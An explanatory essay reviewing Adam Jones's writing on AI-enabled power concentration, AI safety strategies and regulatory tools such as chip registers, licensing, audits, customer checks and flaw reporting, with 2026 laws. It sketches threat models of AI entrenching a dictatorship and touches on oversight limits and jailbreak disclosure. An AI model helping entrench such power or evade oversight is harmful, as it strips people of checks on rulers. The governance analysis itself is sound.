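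Together, the two texts explain how AI could remove the checks on a ruler. The 2024 overview says that a totalitarian government has so far needed millions of willing officials, and that AI could do their work by censoring messages, watching dissidents and operating weapons. It also says that such regimes are vulnerable when a dictator dies, and that an AI, which is hard to "kill", could keep the regime in place after the death. The essay adds that a population whose work nobody needs has lost its economic leverage.

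This argument is weakest on the size of the leader's advantage. If rivals were only months behind, and armies and factories took years to rebuild around AI, several groups would have similar systems and none could ignore the others. An intelligence explosion could produce a bigger lead, but Jones doesn't argue in the essay that one is likely. The comparison with oil is also less gloomy than it looks, because Norway, whose oil savings Jones wanted someone to write about, shows that good institutions can survive sudden wealth. Norway still needed its citizens to work, though. Jones also says almost nothing in the essay about what to do, beyond calling for solutions before advanced AI arrives.

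### Would alignment solve these too?

One reader of the essay argued that alignment would solve all three problems. The reader said companies have every reason to use a working alignment method, because otherwise they would die along with everyone else. If AI is aligned with human values, people don't need economic power, because the AI will look after them. Nobody could force a winner with bad intentions to share, and a winner with good intentions shouldn't share with people who might have bad ones.

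Jones accepted part of this. He agreed that if "alignment" means making AI act in humanity's best interests, achieving it would probably solve the problems of power and economics, though it would make coordination harder. But he was using the word to mean making AI do what its creators intend, which an AI can do while "not being great for the world". He prefers this narrower meaning because it splits the work into smaller problems and because many developers seem to be aiming for it. On sharing, he replied that people can still influence who wins and how the winner will behave.

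The reader conceded that he had used "alignment" in two senses. He said that under the narrower one, the economic problem becomes the problem of power, because the outcome depends on how the winners choose to treat everyone else. His point about coordination is weaker. He assumes that developers know what will kill them, but a company may think the danger is small, or that its method already works, and skimp on safety in good faith.

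Others thought the essay was too vague about what it proposed. One commenter said that the term "power distribution" assumes its own solution, and split the problem into four tasks: settling conflicts of interest fairly, keeping AI out of the wrong hands, giving people reason to trust the arrangement, and getting them to accept it. Another expected governments to take control of any project once they saw its potential. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs call a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War a warning shot for this kind of risk.

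### Too many hands or too few

Jones's concern about power is now common enough that people have written introductions to it. Rose Hadshar wrote one, *Extreme power concentration*, for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. She says power is still fairly widely spread today, although almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. In *New 80k problem profile*, she summarises how automation could change that by reducing the value of human labour, giving small groups huge AI workforces, and, if there is an intelligence explosion, putting one developer far ahead of the rest.

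Hadshar's argument is close to Jones's but better organised. She treats the falling value of labour as one cause of concentrated power, where Jones lists economics as a separate problem, and she says openly that a single developer's lead depends on an intelligence explosion. In an interview written up by Zershaaneh Qureshi, she says that existing checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speed, so someone with a vast, fast AI workforce might get round them. The 80,000 Hours profile adds that people in power would use AI to keep it, and that only a few dozen people are known to be working on the risk.

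In the biography on his site, Jones describes a dilemma. If many people control powerful AI, some may use it for catastrophic attacks such as bioterrorism. If only a few control it, the result might be "a stable totalitarian state". He expands on the first danger in a comment on LessWrong. He doubts that individuals will train dangerously misaligned models before large companies do, because he doesn't expect anyone to find a trick that makes training vastly cheaper. He worries more that individuals will adapt a model that a company has released. He says controlling chips would do little to stop this, except perhaps by preventing large companies from releasing such models.

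Some people would rather risk leaving power in too few hands than in too many. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) starts where Jones does, with AI that follows instructions and may therefore leave a few people in charge, but takes a more favourable view of that outcome. Another argument for concentrated power is that if superintelligent AI makes attacking easier than defending, somebody has to stop it spreading, and will need a lot of power to do so, especially as training gets cheaper. This is a good argument for having an enforcer, but it doesn't show that the enforcer must be free of courts, elections or outside inspection. Jones and Hadshar are worried about the lack of such checks.

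*All Watched Over* (2026) takes the opposite side and argues that no party should have a monopoly on intelligence, including the AI itself. Its example is the United States, which has lasted 250 years because of its checks and balances rather than the virtue of its presidents. The essay accepts that developers should train safeguards into their models, but argues that a well-behaved model can't replace democracy.

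It may be possible to avoid both dangers, because people can use an AI without controlling it. A comment on *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people* points out that companies already sell access to their best models while restricting what customers can do with them. Many people benefit, but a random customer can't use the model to build a nuclear weapon. The commenter thinks this could continue with superintelligence only if it became much harder for anyone to seize control, including the company that made it. Restricted access reduces the danger of giving powerful AI to many people, but someone still has to restrain the company selling it.

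### What he found in other people's plans

In January 2025 Jones spent more than 100 hours on AI safety strategy, reading over fifty plans and interviewing more than ten researchers. He published the result, *Key paths, plans and strategies to AI safety success*, on BlueDot Impact's blog and updated it that June. It sorts the plans into seven strategies.

| Strategy | How it would work |
|---|---|
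| International safe actors race ahead | A coalition of countries builds advanced AI first, perhaps in a shared laboratory like CERN |
| Cooperative international deterrence | Countries agree not to build the most dangerous systems and let inspectors check |
| Hostile international deterrence | States use threats or sabotage to hold back rivals' AI projects |
| Domestic safe actors race ahead | A careful company or government project takes the lead and uses it responsibly |
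| Societal resilience | Society builds defences strong enough to withstand powerful AI |
| Muddling through | People take many useful measures without agreeing on one overall plan |
| A combination | Different groups pursue several strategies at once |

Jones favours combining the strategies, with each group doing what it is best at while staying "loosely coordinated" with the others. Nobody knows which approach will work, so he wants to try several. He also thinks some strategies help each other. For instance, deterrence gives careful developers more time, and resilience protects society from the few who are not deterred.

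Jones says less about how the plans might clash. A government that is racing to build AI first will find it hard to persuade others to stop, and a policy of sabotage puts careful projects at risk along with reckless ones. Loose coordination may not be enough to settle such conflicts. BlueDot Impact's *What makes a good AI safety plan* asks whether a plan has backups when parts of it fail, and whether newcomers can quickly see what they would do. A combination of plans does well on backups, but newcomers could struggle to find a role in it.

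Both strategies in which safe actors race ahead also depend on somebody using a decisive lead well, and *Alignment Is Not All You Need* says nobody should count on that. Jones's own alignment plan is in the domestic group. It would limit AI's harmful abilities, reduce its harmful motives and control what it does, then use human-level AI to help align superintelligence. Even if the whole plan worked, it would still matter who gave the AI its instructions. He puts *The AI Regulator's Toolbox*, his catalogue of measures for governments, under muddling through.

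## What does he say an AI regulator could do?

Jones wrote *The AI regulator's toolbox* (2024) after people working in AI governance complained to him about how little research there was on the measures available to regulators. It was his project for BlueDot's governance course, which he was taking partly to check its quality. He explains about two dozen practices, grouped by whether they apply before training, after training, after release, or throughout an AI system's life. Each entry makes sense on its own, and most come with an introductory reading. For about ten practices, he found nothing that was both easy and free to read, and he printed question marks instead.

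Jones says earlier surveys described the kinds of work people do in AI governance, such as advocacy, but rarely the practices the resulting policies would introduce. That is less true of *Advanced AI governance* (2023), a literature review that covers concrete proposals, including licensing and safety practices within laboratories. But Jones was writing for beginners, and he mostly explains how each practice would work. He borrows heavily from banking and cybersecurity, and says much of the useful work would be copying what already works there.

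### Tracking the chips

Compute governance focuses on chips because only a few companies can make them, whereas the main algorithms are public and much of the data is on the internet. By Jones's 2024 figures, NVIDIA designs 80–95% of AI chips, TSMC manufactures 90% of the best ones, and ASML makes all of the machines that print their finest circuits. A government could make companies report who buys or rents chips, or ban sales to certain countries, as the United States already does. It could also require hardware safeguards that would help inspectors check compliance with a future treaty. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, which Jones recommends as an introduction, adds that training an advanced system takes tens of thousands of chips, which are hard to acquire unnoticed.

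In *OHGOOD*, a separate post, Jones designs an international non-profit, the Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database, that would keep a register of AI chips and their owners. Each chip would carry an identifier that is hard to remove or forge, ideally a cryptographic key. Buyer and seller would both confirm a sale, and cloud companies would report who was renting their chips. The register would not cover small purchases by people such as gamers. Jones would make the register public by default.

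A treaty could oblige companies to take part, but Jones thinks a refundable deposit might be easier to set up. The manufacturer would pay perhaps 5% of a chip's price, and whoever owned the chip would get the money back in five instalments over five years. On a $40,000 chip, that means a deposit of $2,000 and five payments of $400. Inspectors would check a random sample of entries, and owners with inaccurate ones could lose part of the deposit. The scheme needs agreement at only one stage of the supply chain. However, losing $2,000 would hardly deter someone determined to hide a $40,000 chip. The deposit would probably be more useful for detecting hidden chips, since inspectors could use unclaimed money to identify which owner to investigate.

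Jones warns that tracking could invade people's privacy, and that a country that saw how many chips its rival had might rush to catch up. He adds that the deposit would be hardest on start-ups and that thieves might use the register to follow shipments. He responds to the privacy concern that the register would leave out almost all the world's chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues similarly, in defence of another proposal, that a phone or laptop that costs less than a $40,000 chip can't contain one.

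A reader of *OHGOOD* raised a more basic objection. The reader thought the register would help if most of the danger came from big data centres and large training runs, but didn't think it did. In reply, Jones conceded that controlling chips would do little about individuals who adapt a released model. A chip register is therefore a way to supervise large developers, and a regulator would need other tools for everyone else.

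### Licences and audits

Under a licensing system, a developer would need official permission to train or release models above some level of capability. The regulator could license the whole company, as with banks, or approve particular training runs, as with clinical trials. It would have to keep updating the threshold as models changed.

Jones sees serious drawbacks to licensing. It could concentrate the market in a few companies, which would add to his worry about rule by a few. It could also delay useful applications, including some that reduce the harm AI does. Regulators might become overconfident about the firms they had licensed. And a firm might use its licence to make other, unregulated products look safe, as he says has happened in financial services.

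In a third-party audit, outside experts inspect a company's models and procedures. Jones gives several reasons why this was difficult in 2024. Companies didn't want to hand over model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because an auditor might leak them. Nobody had worked out how to let auditors see inside a model remotely, and auditors had no well-regarded standards to meet. An auditor who finds a problem also makes trouble for the company, and no law required companies to let one in.

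### Checking customers

Banks have to verify who their customers are, find out what they want the account for, and judge how risky they are. Jones would have AI companies do the same, and use what they learn to decide what each customer can get a model to do.

| Customer | Asks about making new pathogens | Asks for help with cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic biology professor at a recognised laboratory | Allowed | Suspicious |
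| Security firm with a proven identity, which attacks systems to test them | Suspicious | Allowed |
| Applicant who claims to be such a firm, but whose identity doesn't add up | Refused | Refused |

The professor and the security firm have both proved who they are, and each can use only the dangerous abilities their work calls for. A request outside that work is a warning sign. The third applicant, who may also have loose ties to a hostile state's intelligence service, gets no access. The company might report the attempt to the police, as a bank would.

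The scheme relies on credentials, so it wouldn't stop a professor who meant harm. It therefore needs the two related practices Jones lists alongside it: filtering individual prompts and answers, and monitoring for suspicious patterns over time. It also works only while the company runs the model itself, because anyone who has downloaded a model can use it without being a customer.

### Reporting flaws and accidents

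Jones distinguishes incident monitoring from disclosure programmes. Incident monitoring means investigating failures and near misses to find out what contributed to them, then sharing the lessons. Disclosure programmes let outsiders report a flaw before it does damage, sometimes for a reward. He suggests sending all such reports through a central body modelled on Resolver, a British service for consumer complaints. It would pass the reports on to the companies and record how they responded.

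Jones had tested the existing channels for reporting flaws and found that most worked badly. AI companies had made voluntary commitments to the US and UK governments about receiving such reports. For *How are voluntary commitments on vulnerability reporting*, Jones reviewed sixteen companies' processes in February 2024, sent in test reports, and marked each company out of 20. Google and NVIDIA got full marks, while Anthropic scored 13, OpenAI 12, Amazon 6 and Stability AI 1. Jones found every company's press contact within minutes, but twelve of the sixteen scored below 17, a mark they could have earned just by listing an email address for reports and answering its messages.

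The marks are one person's judgment of a single month, and a reader pointed out that Jones hadn't tracked which companies offered rewards. Later work also found patchy compliance. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on all eight of their 2023 commitments, and the average score was only about half. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends a central organisation much like the one Jones suggested. It explains that researchers who find a flaw often tell nobody, or tell only one developer when several have the same problem. In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks.

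### The rest of the toolbox

Before training, developers can filter dangerous material out of the data. They can also write a safety case, as companies in the nuclear and aviation industries do, to give a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Chipmakers can build controls into the hardware. For example, a chip could show roughly where it is by how quickly it answers servers in different places.

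After training a model, developers can run standardised tests of what it can do and what it tends to do. They can also bring in experts for "red-teaming", which is a more open-ended search for weaknesses.

The largest group of measures is for released systems, and includes labels for AI-made content, identifiers for AI agents, gradual release to more users, and a right to challenge automated decisions. Jones says people can easily remove many of the labels, sometimes by accident. He also says that keeping a human in charge of decisions is at best a temporary or partial answer, because nobody can supervise everything a highly capable system does. Scalable oversight is an attempt to increase how much people can supervise.

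The practices that apply throughout include security, technical standards and protection for whistleblowers. Jones complains that almost no AI standards deal with catastrophic harm. On whistleblowing, he cites Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement that would have barred him from taking concerns to a regulator. Kokotajlo expected his refusal to cost him $1.7 million, or 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later changed its contracts. Jones adds that British whistleblowers had no obvious official body to go to anyway.

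Societal adaptation, such as protecting power grids and hospitals from hackers, is close to what Jones calls resilience in his alignment explainer. He argues that it becomes more important with time because a given level of AI ability gets cheaper to train each year, so controls on developers may eventually stop working. Those controls can still give society time to prepare. Adaptation is also his best answer to the reader who worried about individuals with modified models.

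The taxes are meant for a world where AI makes a few companies extremely rich. Under a windfall clause, a company promises to share its profits if they pass a very high threshold, such as 1% of the world's economic output. Jones thinks it will be much easier to get such a promise before the money exists. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* argues that the law offers no satisfactory remedy if the company breaks its promise. Jones is lukewarm about taxes on automation, which he says would do little about the most serious risks.

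One reader pointed out that Jones had left liability and insurance out of his list, and he printed the comment below it. The law could make developers pay for harm to third parties, perhaps even when they had not been careless, and require them to insure against it. If insurers priced the risk correctly, riskier developers would pay more, as they would under a tax on risk. The closest thing in Jones's own text is a levy on AI companies for harm that nobody can trace to a particular system. The omission matters because liability doesn't require a regulator to know in advance which precautions are best. But a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns, and insurers have little experience of AI disasters on which to base prices. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* says they would need new ways of measuring the risks.

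### Powers without enforcement

Jones includes the design of regulators in the list because a law achieves little if nobody enforces it. His example is the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in Britain. Companies had reported to it 50,000 data breaches likely to put people at risk. It had issued 43 penalties since 2018, fewer than one per thousand reports.

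The comparison is rough because criminals can break into a well-defended system, so many of those companies may have done nothing wrong. Even so, a company deciding how much to spend on security could reasonably expect never to pay a fine. Larger penalties might change that. Clifford Chance's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (2025) reports that the ICO fined Capita £14 million and Advanced £3.07 million. Jones expects AI regulators to have staffing problems too, because governments pay far less than AI companies and often hire people for the wrong qualities.

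Regulators may already have some powers over AI companies. In *OpenAI's cybersecurity is probably regulated by NIS*, Jones argues that British and European rules on network and information systems (NIS) apply to OpenAI. The rules cover online search engines run by companies above a certain size. They define a search engine as a service that can, in principle, search all websites on any subject and return links. ChatGPT does this when someone asks it to search the web. If Jones is right, OpenAI must take suitable security measures, report significant incidents to the ICO, and accept inspections. He warns that he isn't a lawyer. He left out Anthropic's Claude because it couldn't browse the web at the time. It now can, so his reasoning would probably apply to Anthropic too.

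In Britain, the ICO would enforce these duties, though he had criticised it for hardly ever using its powers. The government has proposed a bill to strengthen the rules. It would raise penalties, tighten incident reporting, and extend the rules to data centres and managed IT providers, according to Freshfields' *UK plans major cyber security reforms* (2025). The bill had its second reading in January 2026, according to TLT's *The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. Data centres run AI models, so the bill could affect AI companies regardless of how the courts define a search engine.

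### What had become law by late 2026

When Jones published the list, the main commitments on frontier AI (the most capable models) were voluntary. By December 2026, the EU and three American states had laws governing these models. The details of the state laws below come from Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

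| Law | Takes effect | Main duties for the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025 for general-purpose models | Test the riskiest models, keep them secure, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Register, publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
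| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to the other states, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

Of the five practices, incident reporting has advanced furthest, but the state laws are narrower than what Jones described. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that in New York the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident if it leads to death or injury. Jones wanted regulators to learn from near misses too. He also wanted companies to share what went wrong, usually in public, once they had fixed it, but New York's reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) suggests that states could at least exchange the reports confidentially through a platform that financial regulators already use.

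New York also shows how slowly a regulator starts work. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the hire in September, a little over three months before the RAISE Act was due to take effect. The state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law's main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any of them.

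Audits have come partly through law and partly through agreements. Illinois will be the first state to require them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Having evaluators work inside the company largely solves the access problem Jones described, because the model weights don't have to leave the company. But each company chose its own evaluators and could decide not to renew the arrangement, which is a good reason to want a law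 as well.

Officials can find it harder to get access to models. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that in 2026 the Commission was still pressing for access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities.

Companies have adopted customer checks mainly by choice. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) describes how Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. These organisations resemble Jones's verified security firm, except that Anthropic picked them itself instead of setting a test that any firm could pass.

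None of the four laws requires a licence to train a model, though New York requires developers to register. Even a voluntary federal system has struggled. CIO Dive reports that in 2026 the Trump administration pulled an order that would have let agencies review models before release if developers agreed. Some companies now want more rules, including OpenAI, which has asked California to add to SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Large companies can afford to comply more easily than small ones, so Jones's worry that regulation could entrench them still applies.

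The chip register is furthest from being law. The RAISE Act uses computing power to decide which models it covers, with a threshold of 10^26 training operations. But it relies on developers to identify themselves, and a register like OHGOOD would help the state find any that didn't.
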